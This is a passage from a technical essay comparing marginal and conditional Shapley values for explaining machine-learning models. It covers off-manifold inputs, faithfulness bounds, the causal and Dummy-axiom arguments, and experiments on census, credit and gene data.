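The same calculation for $f$ gives $(0.5,\,0)$. Conditional Shapley values are $(0.25,\,0.25)$ for both models.

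The attributions add up to 0.5 for either model, and only the split differs. Any split is possible, because the model $x_1+c\,(x_1-x_2)$ makes the same predictions on real data for every number $c$, and its marginal values are $0.5+0.5c$ and $-0.5c$.

Other perturbation methods have the same problem. If the true outcome equals $x_1$, shuffling $x_2$ doesn't change the squared error of $f$ but raises that of $h$ from 0 to 0.5 per row. If LIME swaps each removed value for its opposite and applies no penalty, it gives the coefficients $(1,0)$ for $f$ and $(2,-1)$ for $h$.

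### Adding terms that are zero on the data

The two models differ by $x_1-x_2$, which is zero in every real row. Frye and colleagues generalize this. If the real data satisfy a constraint $\Psi(x)=0$, one can add any multiple of $\Psi$ to any of the model's inputs, and no real prediction changes:

$$f\big(x_1,\dots,x_i+c\,\Psi(x),\dots,x_n\big)=f(x)\quad\text{whenever }\Psi(x)=0$$

The model $h$ is $f$ with $x_1-x_2$ added to its first input. On a $k$-dimensional data manifold, each of the $n-k$ constraints can be added to any of the $n$ inputs, which gives $n(n-k)$ independent ways to alter the model without changing its predictions on real data. For the seven abalone measurements, where $k$ is about 1, that is about $7\times 6=42$.

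Yes/no features can satisfy constraints too. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from US census data, where a splice can combine the marital status "never married" with the relationship "husband". If each entry is coded as 1 when it applies and 0 when it doesn't, and the records contain no errors, the product of the two is 0 for every person. A model could therefore add a thousand times that product to its output without changing its predictions for anyone in the census. Its marginal Shapley values would change a great deal, because both entries are 1 in some splices.

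Conditional Shapley values average the model's output over inputs that occur in the data, so they are the same for any two models that agree on all such inputs. Frye and colleagues describe them as measuring how the model depends on the information in a feature, not how the feature enters the model's formula. In the example, each feature alone carries all the information, so each gets half the credit.

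Few constraints in real data hold exactly, but a weaker version of the argument still applies. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99. The difference $x_1-x_2$ has a standard deviation of 0.14 in real rows and 1.41 when the two values come from different rows. Adding this difference to a model's output therefore changes the output ten times as much on spliced rows as on real ones.

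### How such pairs arise by accident

Models that agree on all real data but differ elsewhere can arise without anyone designing them. When two columns are identical, a linear regression has infinitely many best fits, because any two coefficients with the right sum give the same predictions on that data. The software's tie-breaking method determines which fit it returns.

Strong correlation has nearly the same effect. Suppose the outcome is $x_1$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, the features have a correlation of 0.99, and an analyst fits a regression to 100 rows. The two coefficients each have a standard error of about 0.7, but their sum has a standard error of only 0.1. One sample may therefore produce a model close to $x_1$, and the next may produce one close to $2x_1-x_2$. Both models predict well, but for a person one standard deviation above average on both features, the marginal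 attributions are about $(1,0)$ from the first and $(2,-1)$ from the second.

Neural networks start training from random weights, so a second run on the same rows gives a different function. For instance, Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on the same kind of data, and the networks agreed near the data but diverged away from it.

Researchers call a group of models with nearly equal accuracy a Rashomon set. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to such groups. SHAP's faithfulness score, a rank correlation, ranged from 0.58 to 0.66 across the models for California house prices and from 0.20 to 0.35 for wine quality. So SHAP can describe one model better than another that is about equally accurate, though these figures don't separate the effect of unrealistic inputs from other causes.

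*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) isolates this effect with two normal features that have a correlation of 0.85. It compares the true function, $x_1$, with one that is identical in a region holding 99.9% of the data but depends on $x_2$ outside it. Both had zero test error. The marginal Shapley value of $x_2$ was zero in all 500 test cases for the true function, but for the altered function $x_2$ received more credit than $x_1$ in over half of them. The change has such a large effect because marginal Shapley values combine $x_1$ from one point with $x_2$ from another. This amounts to drawing the two features independently, which puts roughly one point in six outside the region.

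### The census-income experiment

Frye and colleagues tested their argument on records of 49,000 people from the 1994 US census. They trained a neural network to predict from 13 features whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and it was right for 85% of the people in the test set. They also produced a second network that was equally accurate and made the same prediction as the first for 98.5% of the data. The second network's marginal Shapley value for sex, averaged over the data, was zero. The conditional Shapley values were similar for both networks.

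The zero accurately describes how the second network treats the sex column, but it is a poor guide to whether the network treats men and women alike, since other columns, such as "husband", also reveal a person's sex. To check this, an auditor can compare the predictions for men and women on real records. This comparison needs no synthetic inputs, and it would give nearly the same result for both networks, because they disagree about only about 700 people. Relying on such explanations is more dangerous when someone wants to mislead the auditor. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues note in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* that researchers have built models whose bias LIME and SHAP fail to show.

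Conditional values offer less protection than the argument suggests, because constraints in real data have exceptions. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ disagree in one row in a thousand. For the case $(1,1)$, the conditional value of knowing $x_1$ is 1 under $f$ and 1.001 under $h$, so the explanations barely differ. But for the rare case $(1,0)$, $f$ predicts 1 and $h$ predicts 2, so no method whose attributions add up to the prediction could give both models the same explanation.

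*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee et al., 2022) proves a general version of this result. It calls a value function robust if changing the model shifts the value function by at most a fixed multiple of the size of the change, measured as the largest change in output after weighting each input by its probability density. Neither marginal nor conditional value functions meet this definition. Conditional ones fail because, when a case has a rare combination of known values, the conditional average covers only rare inputs, and a model can change a lot on rare inputs while the weighted change stays small.

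They also ran their own test on the census data, with two networks that made the same prediction for over 99% of the test points. From one network to the other, the marginal value for sex became negative, while the conditional value kept its sign but fell by more than half. That drop is far larger than one would expect from exact conditional values when the models agree so closely, so estimation errors probably account for part of it.

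### Faithfulness scores on synthetic inputs

Researchers often check an explanation by computing a faithfulness score, which measures how accurately the explanation describes what the model does over some set of inputs. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) break such scores into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good result on each, and how to combine the results. One score in their survey, comprehensiveness, is computed by deleting the words an explanation marks as important and recording how far the model's output falls. Seven of the eight scores they analyse average the results over the altered inputs, and the other takes a correlation.

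An average over synthetic inputs says little about real ones if the synthetic inputs are mostly unrealistic. Let $g$ be a surrogate, a simple model that is meant to imitate the model being explained, and let $e(x)$ be its error at $x$. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of $x$ in real data and $q(x)$ its probability among the synthetic inputs. Then

$$\sum_x p(x)\,e(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,e(x)\ \le\ \max_x\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\ \sum_x q(x)\,e(x)$$

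The error on real data is at most the error on synthetic data times the largest ratio of the two probabilities. (For continuous features, densities replace the probabilities.)

In the earlier example, ten pairs of yes/no features always agree, so there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible real inputs, each with probability $1/2^{10}$. If a test draws all 20 features at random, each of the $2^{20}$ combinations has probability $1/2^{20}$. The ratio of real probability to test probability is therefore 1,024 for every real input.

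A surrogate that is wrong on every real input and right on all the others has an average error of $1/1{,}024$, or about 0.001, in the test. Someone who reads "99.9% faithful" would trust an explanation that is wrong for every actual person. A test with 5,000 random inputs would include about five real ones. This test alone can guarantee an error below 5% on real data only if the average error is below 0.005%.

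The ratio depends on how the test makes its inputs. If the test shuffles a single column, half the rows stay real and the ratio is 2. The ratio is about 5 for the splices that SHAP uses, averaged over many cases.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, prove a bound of the same type for linear explanations of yes/no features. Their test draws neighbours of the case, and the probability of a neighbour falls by a factor of $e^{-\sigma}$ for each feature that differs from the case. The fidelity error is the explanation's average error over all neighbours. But a person who receives the explanation cares more about cases that it scores the same as their own. If a loan explanation cites only income and debt, this group includes every applicant who matches on those two features. The relevance error measures how far the model's outputs for this group differ from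 its output for the case.

If the explanation uses at most $k$ features and reproduces the model's output for the case itself, then

$$\text{relevance error}\ \le\ (1+e^{-\sigma})^k\times\text{fidelity error}$$

The factor appears because the matching group may be a small share of all neighbours, so the average error can be small even when the error within the group is large. With five features, the factor is 32 under uniform sampling ($\sigma=0$), 4.8 at $\sigma=1$ and 1.3 at $\sigma=3$.

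A large $\sigma$ makes this factor small, but, as with LIME's distance weights, neighbours close to the case can still be unrealistic. In the ten-pair example with $\sigma=2$, a neighbour differs from the case in 2.4 of the 20 features on average, but only about 9% of neighbours are possible inputs, so both errors in the bound are mostly errors on impossible inputs.

### Average error and worst error

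One response is to require a small error on every input. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) compares the expected error, which is an average over some distribution, with the worst-case error, which is the largest disagreement anywhere in the input space. A bound on the expected error doesn't bound the worst-case error, because a small average can hide large errors on some inputs. But the expected error is at most the worst-case error under any distribution, so a bound on the worst case also covers real data, without any density ratio.

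The worst case has a defect of its own, though. Compare the surrogate above, here called A, with a surrogate B that is right on all 1,024 real inputs and wrong on everything else:

| Measure of error | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all $2^{20}$ inputs | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Worst over all $2^{20}$ inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Average over real inputs | 1 | 0 |
| Worst over real inputs | 1 | 0 |

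Average error over all inputs ranks A and B in the wrong order for anyone who will only use real inputs. Worst-case error over all inputs reveals A's flaw but doesn't distinguish A from B. Using it would also mean rejecting a surrogate for a single mistake on an off-manifold input, such as a pregnant man.

The worst case is also harder to compute. A program can check all million or so combinations of 20 yes/no features, but not those of 100, and a random sample can miss the one input where the surrogate fails. A surrogate's average error on held-out real rows, where the density ratio is 1, is much easier to measure. Surrogate B would pass that test perfectly, but the test doesn't measure its errors elsewhere.

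### The reply: the models really are different

Defenders of marginal Shapley values can reply that $f$ and $h$ are different functions, so a good explanation should distinguish them. Suppose one of the two databases fails and fills its column with zeros, so that a record changes from $(1,1)$ to $(1,0)$. Then $f$ still predicts 1, but $h$ predicts 2. The marginal values of $(1,-0.5)$ for $h$ give some warning of this, because they show that $h$ puts a large weight on one column and offsets it with the other. The conditional values give no warning, and they also credit $x_2$ with 0.25 under $f$, which never uses it.

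The same reply applies when correlations weaken over time, or when a model moves to a hospital where doctors order tests differently. It is weaker for combinations that could only come from a typing error, such as a pregnant man, unless the question is how the model handles typing errors.

People also change one feature at a time. Shanklin and colleagues discuss the notices that US lenders must send to explain why they refused credit, which are partly meant to help applicants find mistakes in their records. If an applicant gets a single wrong entry corrected, the lender's model receives an input that differs from the old one only in that entry, no matter how strongly the features are correlated in the training data.

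However, marginal Shapley values are not a reliable answer to that applicant's question. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. A missed payment adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. If SHAP fills in absent features from one approved applicant, it gives the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payment and the inquiries. If the credit-use entry is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it, although correcting it would lower the log-odds by 4. Running the model on the corrected record would show this drop. SHAP includes that comparison but averages it with others in which the credit history has also changed to the approved applicant's, and in those the credit-use entry makes no difference.

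## Should absent features be filled in independently or conditionally?

Marginal and conditional Shapley values differ only in how they fill in absent features. Let $x_S$ be the known values of the case and $X$ a random row of real data. The marginal and conditional value functions are

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\,\big|\,X_S=x_S\big]$$

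The marginal function averages over all rows of the data, and the conditional one only over rows that match the case on the known features. If the features are independent, the two averages are the same.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional formula and used the marginal one as an approximation. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), and then Frye and colleagues, tried to improve on this by estimating the conditional formula itself. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that this was no improvement, because the marginal formula was the right definition. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) also rejected conditional filling in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose of the explanation.

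### Inputs as causes of the output

Janzing and colleagues start from a distinction that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made central to the study of causes: observing that a variable has some value is different from setting it to that value. Suppose three variables $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ all affect an outcome $Y$, and are correlated because they share a hidden cause. Someone wants to know the average outcome if they set $X_1$ to $x_1$ by hand. Looking up the rows where $X_1$ already equals $x_1$ gives the wrong answer, because $X_2$ and $X_3$ also tend to be unusual in those rows. The right answer leaves $X_2$ and $X_3$ with their ordinary distribution:

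$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid do(X_1=x_1)\big]=\int \mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid x_1,x_2,x_3\big]\,p(x_2,x_3)\,dx_2\,dx_3$$

Replacing $p(x_2,x_3)$ with $p(x_2,x_3\mid x_1)$ would give the ordinary conditional average, which mixes the effect of $X_1$ with those of the other two.

A model's output has causes as well, namely the numbers that someone feeds into it. Janzing and colleagues therefore separate a person's true features from the inputs to the model. The two are normally equal, but a clerk could type 90 kilograms into the weight field for a person who weighs 60, and the height field would not change. On this view, treating a coalition as known means setting those inputs by hand and leaving the rest alone. If $Y$ now stands for the model's output, this gives

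$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]$$

which is the marginal value function. The argument doesn't depend on how height and weight affect each other in the world. It needs only the fact that the inputs determine the output.

Their example is the model $f=x_1$ from the previous section, with its two yes/no features that always agree. Under conditional filling, adding $x_2$ first moves the value from $\tfrac12$ to $x_1$, because $x_2$ determines $x_1$, and adding it second changes nothing. The average over the two orders is $\phi_2=\tfrac{x_1}{2}-\tfrac14$, so the unused feature gets $\tfrac14$ when it equals 1 and $-\tfrac14$ when it equals 0. Marginal filling gives it zero in both cases.

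The features don't have to be identical for this to happen. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the conditional values for a linear model $\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$ whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$:

$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}\big(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2\big),\qquad \phi_2=\beta_2x_2+\frac{\rho}{2}\big(\beta_1x_2-\beta_2x_1\big)$$

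If the model ignores the first feature ($\beta_1=0$), that feature still receives an attribution of $\rho\beta_2x_1/2$. With $\rho=0.9$ and $\beta_2=1$, the unused feature gets 0.45 and the used one gets 0.55 for a person who is one standard deviation above average on both.

Rozenfeld goes further and calls the conditional approach fundamentally flawed. With two features, the Shapley value averages over the two orders in which they can be added. He shows that one order gives the credits that a causal version of Shapley values would assign if $X_1$ caused $X_2$, and the other gives the credits it would assign if $X_2$ caused $X_1$. Conditional values therefore average credits based on two incompatible assumptions, which he says mistakes correlation for causation.

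The algebra is right, but I don't think the conclusion follows unless every explanation has to be causal, which Rozenfeld assumes. A conditional average is also a prediction from partial information. A doctor who knows a patient's weight can better guess the patient's height without believing that either causes the other.

Rozenfeld regards extrapolation, the main objection to marginal filling, as a practical problem that better data or better models can at least partly fix. That may be true in general, but it does little to help someone who already has the model. The regression on Boston homes predicted about minus a million dollars for a spliced input, which made its SHAP values useless.

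### The Dummy axiom

Sundararajan and Najmi turn the objection to crediting unused features into a formal requirement that dummy features receive no credit. A feature is a dummy if changing its value alone never changes the model's output, meaning that $f(a,z)=f(b,z)$ for all values $a$ and $b$ of the feature and every setting $z$ of the other features.

The Dummy axiom requires that every dummy feature has an attribution of zero. Marginal Shapley values satisfy it and conditional ones don't.

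In Sundararajan and Najmi's example, a model computes $y^2$ from two features, $x$ and $y$. Almost all rows are $(1,1)$ or $(1,2)$, in equal numbers, so the average output is close to 2.5. The row to explain is $(5,5)$, which is very rare and has an output of 25. Knowing either $x=5$ or $y=5$ is enough to identify the row, so conditional filling gives each feature half of the difference from the average, about 11.25. They worry that in a fairness audit, conditional values could make a model appear to use a forbidden feature that it actually ignores.

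They found the same thing in real data. They fitted a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients from ten features, and the fitting method set seven coefficients to zero. Conditional filling still gave all seven of those features nonzero attributions. The sizes of these attributions are not very reliable, because they also changed with how closely another patient had to resemble the patient being explained to count as a match.

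This does not contradict Shapley's axioms, as Janzing and colleagues and Sundararajan and Najmi both point out. Under Shapley's dummy axiom, a player gets nothing if joining a coalition never changes its value. With conditional filling, adding $x_2$ to the empty coalition changes its value from $\tfrac12$ to $x_1$, so the game has no dummy player even though the model has a dummy feature.

The stricter axiom assumes that a model's outputs on impossible inputs matter, because its definition of a dummy covers every combination of feature values, including those that never occur. For the pair of features that always agree, $x_2$ is a dummy in $f=x_1$ but not in $h=2x_1-x_2$, although the two models differ only on the impossible inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Anyone who thinks outputs on impossible inputs are irrelevant has no reason to accept the axiom in this form.

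Yeh and colleagues offer a weaker version of the axiom, in which a feature must get zero credit only if neither the model nor the data's probability density depends on it. In the example, the density depends on $x_2$ even though the model doesn't, since $(1,1)$ has probability $\tfrac12$ and $(1,0)$ has probability zero. So giving credit to $x_2$ doesn't violate this version.

Sundararajan and Najmi also object to averaging over background rows. Suppose $f=x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, each is either 1 or 2, and they equal 2 with probabilities $p$ and $q$ respectively. At $(2,2)$, the attributions are $1-p$ and $1-q$, which differ whenever $p\neq q$ even though $f$ is symmetric in its inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to take all the absent values from one chosen baseline row. Janzing and colleagues reply that the unequal credit makes sense, because a value further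 from its average contributes more to an unusual output.

### An outlier detector with a known answer

Frye and colleagues compared independent and conditional filling on a problem where they knew the right explanation. They generated 10,000 rows with 20 features each. Each row has a hidden variable $z$, equally likely to be 0 or 1. In 99% of rows, all 20 features are noisy readings of $z$. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features are noisy readings of the opposite value. An outlier might have its first five features near 0 and the other fifteen near 1.

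They then trained an isolation forest, a set of random trees that flags points that are easy to separate from the rest. It classified every point correctly. A row is an outlier because its first five features disagree with the other fifteen, so Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless those five had the five largest attributions. About a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong with the least noise (a standard deviation of 0.01), and two-thirds were wrong with the most (0.15). Conditional explanations were wrong far less often at every noise level.

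Splicing creates new outliers. Suppose the coalition contains features 6 to 10 of the outlier above, all near 1. Half of the background rows are near 0 in every feature, and splicing the known values into one of these gives a row with five features near 1 and fifteen near 0. The forest scores this row as an outlier, and features 6 to 10 receive some of the attribution.

A simplified detector shows how much this matters. Let it output 1 if a row mixes high and low features and 0 otherwise, and ignore the few outliers in the background data. With marginal filling, the value rises to $\tfrac12$ when the first feature becomes known, because half the background rows disagree with it. It reaches 1 when the first feature of the other kind arrives. With conditional filling, the value stays at 0 until the coalition contains both kinds, and then it jumps to 1. Averaging over all orders gives these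 attributions:

| Filling | Each of the 5 odd features | Each of the other 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.10 | 0.033 |
| Conditional | 0.15 | 0.017 |

Marginal filling reduces the right features' advantage from ninefold to threefold but still ranks them first. The wrong rankings in the experiment therefore probably also come from a real forest's uneven scores for different splices.

Outlier detection is an unusually hard test for marginal filling because the model is meant to react when correlations break, and splicing breaks them. The error rate could be much lower than two-thirds for a credit-scoring model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs.

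### Negative shares of accuracy

Frye and colleagues also look at global Shapley values, which summarise a whole data set. For each row, they explain the probability the model gives to the correct label, then average the attributions over all rows. These global values add up to the model's average probability for the correct label, minus the average it would give that label with no information about each row. Each value can naturally be read as a feature's share of the model's accuracy.

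Marginal filling can make a share negative. Frye and colleagues show this with two yes/no features, which one can think of as the severity of a disease and the intensity of treatment, and a label for whether the patient dies. To put numbers on it, suppose that half the patients are severely ill, that 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild cases receive intensive treatment, and that the risk of death is

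$$0.2+0.7\times\text{severe}-0.1\times\text{treated}$$

If a model has learned these risks exactly, the global value of treatment is $-0.023$ with marginal filling and $+0.054$ with conditional filling.

Both numbers make sense. In the formula, treatment lowers the predicted risk, but 73% of treated patients die, because most of them were very ill to begin with. So on average the treatment term pushes the prediction away from the actual outcome. Yet knowing whether a patient was treated helps predict death. Without any features, the average probability for the correct label is 0.5, and knowing only the treatment raises it by 0.106. If severity is already known, treatment adds 0.002. The conditional value is the average of these two gains.

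An analyst who dropped the column because of the negative number would make the model slightly worse. Frye and colleagues also found a large negative value in real data, when they trained a neural network to predict whether an abalone was older than the median age.

### A check against 1,024 forests

The agreement between the conditional value and the gains in the treatment example is a consequence of a general result. If a model gives the true probability of each label, then

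$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[p(y\mid X)\,\big|\,X_S=x_S\big]=p(y\mid x_S)$$

When absent features are filled in conditionally on the known ones, a perfect model's average prediction is the best possible prediction from the known features alone. Its conditional values therefore describe how informative each feature is about the outcome, regardless of how the model works internally.

Frye and colleagues tested this on a survey of drug use. They trained a random forest to predict whether a person had taken LSD from ten yes/no answers about other drugs, such as mushrooms and ecstasy, and it was 82% accurate. Because there were only ten yes/no features, they could find enough matching people to estimate the conditional averages directly. They then trained a separate forest on each of the $2^{10}=1{,}024$ subsets of these features and calculated Shapley values from the forests' accuracies.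 These values agreed with the original forest's conditional Shapley values but not with its marginal ones.

This is good evidence that conditional values measure the information in the data. It doesn't show that they explain the original forest better, because the 1,023 other forests are different models. A feature that the original forest ignored could still be useful to a forest trained on that feature alone.

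The same experiment included Tree SHAP, a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, in the mode that needs no background data. When a tree splits on an unknown feature, this mode follows both branches and weights them by how many training rows went each way. Frye and colleagues found that its values roughly tracked the marginal ones, although some users take the result to be a conditional average. The main difference was that Tree SHAP gave more credit to the most predictive feature, because trees tend to split on it first and the method favours early splits.

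### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues think that both sides are right about different questions. Marginal values are "true to the model", in their phrase, and conditional values are "true to the data". They work with linear models, where the marginal values have a simple formula:

$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average of feature $i$. In a linear model, replacing the background values of feature $i$ with $x_i$ changes the average output by this amount no matter which other features are known, so averaging over all orders gives the same amount.

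One of their examples is $f=x_1+2x_2+3x_3$, evaluated at $(1,1,1)$, where each feature has an average of zero. The marginal values are 1, 2 and 3 regardless of the correlations. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have correlation $\rho$, Rozenfeld's formula gives conditional values of $2+\rho/2$ and $3-\rho/2$, so both approach 2.5 as the correlation approaches 1.

This formula also shows a flaw in the numerical evidence in Janzing and colleagues' paper. They ran linear models on simulated normal data and on measurements from smartphone motion sensors, and found that marginal values had smaller errors than conditional ones. But they measured error against $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, which is the marginal Shapley value, so conditional values could not have had smaller errors.

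Chen and colleagues used health survey data on 25,535 Americans to predict whether a person would die within five years. They fitted a linear model with age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). They then computed attributions with BMI included as a feature. Its marginal value was zero for everyone, but its conditional value was not, because BMI is correlated with features that the model does use. Including BMI also reduced the conditional values of the other features.

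Chen and colleagues see this as a possible way to detect bias. If a lender removed a protected feature from its model but the model still depended on it through correlated features, conditional values would reveal that. The researchers add that simpler tools, such as a correlation analysis, would also work.

However, conditional attributions depend on which features the analyst lists, even if the model never sees them. Suppose a model uses one feature and the analyst lists ten identical copies of it. Whichever copy comes first in an ordering gets all the credit, so averaging over orderings gives each copy a tenth. Someone could therefore make a sensitive feature look unimportant by adding near-duplicates to the list.

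### The loan test and the gene test

Chen and colleagues then try to show that each method does better at its own task. To test explanations of the model, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another in ranked order, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

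For this model, the test favours marginal values by construction. The log-odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so setting feature $i$ to its average lowers them by exactly $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, which is its marginal Shapley value. After $k$ changes, the total drop is the sum of $k$ marginal values. Picking the largest ones first gives the largest possible sum for every $k$, so no other ranking could have done better. Chen and colleagues mention this property of linear models but still present the result as evidence about which explanation is more useful to applicants.

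The test is relevant only to applicants who can change one feature while the others stay the same. That is realistic for correcting a mistake in a credit file, as the previous section discussed. It is less realistic for changes in behaviour, and applicants cannot change some features, such as age.

Suppose a linear model uses only monthly repayments, with a coefficient of 1 on the standardized value. Total debt has a correlation of 0.9 with repayments, and an applicant is two standard deviations above average on both. The marginal Shapley values are 2 for repayments and 0 for debt, while the conditional values are 1.1 and 0.9. Changing the debt field alone would not change the score, but an applicant who pays off a loan lowers both features, so it is reasonable to mention debt. If the two features were correlated only because richer people have more of both, paying off the debt might not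 help. Neither kind of Shapley value can distinguish these situations, because that requires knowing how one feature responds to a change in the other.

In the second test, Chen and colleagues started with data on the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. At each position in the list, the conditional ranking had included more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking, and both did better than chance.

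The lasso explains this result. When several genes are strongly correlated, a lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, and it may not keep the one that matters. Marginal values give the dropped genes zero credit. Conditional values spread the credit over the group, which usually includes the right gene. They also credit correlated genes that don't matter, but in this experiment the benefit outweighed that error.

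Using a different model solves the same problem without conditional values. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with an elastic net, whose penalty allows correlated genes to share the weight. They found about as many true genes with marginal values of the elastic net as with conditional values of the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

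I think this weakens the case for conditional values as a tool for discovery. They average a model's outputs, so they describe the data well only if the model does. A scientist who wants to learn about genes rather than about a particular lasso can fit a better model, or several. Chen and colleagues say that being true to the model is the best choice for most uses of explanation methods.

### Software and practice in 2026

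Researchers have not settled the question. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard in Shapley-based explanation. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, develops confidence intervals for conditional importance scores but warns against treating the conditional version as the only defensible one. He says the two versions estimate different quantities. The independent version measures the effect of changing a model's inputs, while the conditional version measures how much information the features carry about its predictions.

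The most widely used software mostly computes marginal values. Kernel SHAP does so by default, as Sarpong and Commey note. According to an older version of the SHAP documentation, the tree explainer used marginal filling by default but switched to the path-dependent mode if the user gave it no background data. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) also says that the software uses marginal filling whenever the user provides a reference data set. The current documentation lists "auto" as the default and offers the same two modes, so the software presumably still chooses between them in a similar way.

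Two people can therefore run the same software on the same tree model and get different kinds of attribution because one passed in a data set and the other didn't. Frye and colleagues found that the path-dependent values are close to marginal values but skewed towards features near the top of the trees. Neither mode gives true conditional values, which require other software, such as the R package *shapr*.

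A paper that reports "SHAP values" without further detail leaves the reader to guess which value function it used. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, arguing that a ranking means little without the assumptions behind it. I don't know of any count of how many papers state their value function.

A related problem is drawing conclusions about the data from an explanation of the model. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME. They found 150 that used these methods to explain a model, and 42% of those had this problem. For example, some used SHAP values to say which smartphone features customers prefer or what makes hotel guests satisfied. The survey covers only business research, so the share in medicine or biology could be quite different.

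Conditional values are not enough for these researchers, even though they are supposed to be true to the data. Ragodos and colleagues found that SHAP and LIME often got even the direction of an effect wrong in simulations where the true relationship was linear, the model predicted well and the features were independent. With independent features, marginal and conditional filling give the same result, so changing the value function cannot fix these errors.

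For SHAP, the formula $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ shows why. If more advertising raises sales, $\beta_i$ is positive, but a shop that advertises less than average still gets a negative attribution for advertising. A researcher would be wrong to conclude from this that advertising reduces sales. Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing each attribution by $x_i-\mu_i$, which recovers the coefficient in a linear model. They also tried averaging explanations over several accurate models. Both methods helped, but not enough for them to recommend using SHAP or LIME to test hypotheses about data rather than to suggest them.

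Causal conclusions need stronger assumptions. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask when changing a model's input reveals a cause in the world. They give the example of ice cream sales, which can raise a model's prediction of drownings although ice cream drowns nobody. Their measure switches one yes/no feature from 0 to 1 in every row, keeps the other features fixed and averages the change in the prediction. They prove that the result is nonzero exactly for the direct causes of the outcome if four conditions hold:

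- The correlations in the data match the true causal structure.
- The model has learned the probability of the outcome exactly for every combination of features.
- The data set includes all the relevant variables.
- None of the features is an effect of the outcome.

The third condition fails in the ice cream example if the data set doesn't include the weather. The second condition is also a problem when features are strongly dependent, because changing one feature while holding the others fixed creates the same unrealistic rows as marginal filling. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, there are no real rows with $(1,0)$, so no amount of data can show whether the model's prediction there is right.

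## How are conditional Shapley values computed, and how reliable are they?

Computing conditional Shapley values requires the model's average output over rows that match the case being explained on the known features. A large data set contains plenty of rows that match on sex and blood group, but if the known features are weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, each measured to one decimal place, the only match may be the case itself.

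Software therefore has to estimate how the absent features vary given the known ones, separately for every coalition except the empty and full ones, whose values are the average prediction and the prediction itself. That makes 1,022 conditional distributions for 10 features and over a million for 20. Each new case has different known values, so it needs its own set. Marginal filling avoids this work because it uses the same background rows for every coalition and every case.

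### Sampling from a fitted distribution

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, kept the regression step of Kernel SHAP and changed only the way it fills in absent features. Their simplest estimator treats all the features as jointly normal. It computes the means $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the training data once. For any coalition, the absent features then have a normal distribution with mean and covariance

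$$\mu_{\bar S\mid S}=\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S),\qquad \Sigma_{\bar S\mid S}=\Sigma_{\bar S\bar S}-\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{S\bar S}$$

The software draws many sets of values for the absent features from this distribution, combines each set with the known values, runs the model and averages the outputs. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. If the known feature is 2 above its mean, the values drawn for the other have a mean 1.8 above its overall mean and a variance of 0.19.

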